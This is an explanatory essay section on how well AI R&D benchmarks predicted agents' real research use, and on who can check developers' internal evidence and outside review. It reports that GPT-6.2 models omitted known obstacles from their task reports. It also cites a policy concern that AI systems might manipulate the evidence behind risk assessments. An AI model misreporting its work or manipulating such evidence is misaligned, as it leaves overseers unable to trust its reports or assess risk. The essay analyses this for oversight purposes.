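### Did the tests predict this?

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers what it would mean if AI could pass the engineering tests then in development. In one task, the agent had to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version, fine-tune the model and measure the result. In another, it had to fix a timing bug in code for graphics processors.

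Six of the eight expected that an agent able to do such tasks alone would automate a large part of researchers' work, perhaps half of their hours. One said the model-editing task would cover 60% of their time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of many months. Two didn't think the tests mattered much because their own work was harder and more open-ended.

Models have since become very good at tests like these, as Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench showed early in 2026. OpenAI's agent use exceeded its human working time a few months later, so the majority was right that good scores would come before heavy use. The forecast for debugging looks especially accurate. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

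The interviewees were less accurate about timing. Six of the eight doubted that AI would reach this level in the near future, but it did so in less than two years.

It is harder to say whether they were right about hours, because OpenAI's account gives no figure for the time its researchers save, and someone who has to step in during a task saves only part of the time it would have taken. One interviewee foresaw part of this problem. If an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher has to investigate whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Five of the eight interviewees wanted tests to measure partial automation instead of whether an agent could finish a task alone, and OpenAI has mostly recorded partial automation.

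Even if agents automated half of the work, research would at most double in speed. In Anthropic's example, algorithms would then improve 9-fold in a year and computing power threefold. The combined 27-fold gain is one and a half times the normal rate of progress. So the six optimists could be right, and a model could pass every test Owen described, without a company reaching Anthropic's threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher, but its range includes 1.5. The scores therefore gave a fair indication of how much researchers would use agents, but not of how much faster AI would improve.

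### Who can check the evidence

Anyone with enough money can rerun a public benchmark, inspect its tasks and dispute its scoring. But the tasks are tidier than real work, and a developer may have trained its models on similar ones. A developer's internal records cover real work, including the interruptions, but outsiders see only what the developer publishes.

Google's policy gives a good reason to use the records anyway. Criminals might put more effort into misusing a model for hacking than the company's evaluators did, so tests for hacking have to allow for that. But nobody is likely to work harder at using Google's models for AI research than Google does, so its own progress is probably the best available measure of what the models can do in that field. The policy lets the company use this measure alongside tests.

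The argument is less convincing to outsiders, who can't see how hard the company tried or which results it left out. Public reports of AI's research contributions favour successes, as METR notes. Companies also have mixed motives. OpenAI gains from announcing an automated research intern, but a High rating brings scrutiny. It announced the intern three days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model that didn't receive that rating. The two statements are compatible, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but the company decides where to draw the line between them.

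Records can also mislead the company itself. OpenAI used a model to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. Anthropic's policy describes a worse version of this problem. By the time AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so the company would have to consider the possibility that they had manipulated the evidence.

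Outside evaluators could help with both kinds of evidence, but they have had less access to AI R&D than to other risks. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biological risk and hacking but none for self-improvement, the third risk category in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI now says the law should require companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI and publish the results.

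Anthropic's written policy goes further by providing for outside review. A reviewer with no financial interest in the company receives the full risk report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and publishes an assessment of the report's reasoning and redactions. This review is required when the public report has significant redactions and Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed the AI R&D threshold. Anthropic's oversight trust can also ask for a review earlier. METR's October assessment, though heavily redacted, shows that Anthropic sometimes allows outside review when the policy doesn't require it.
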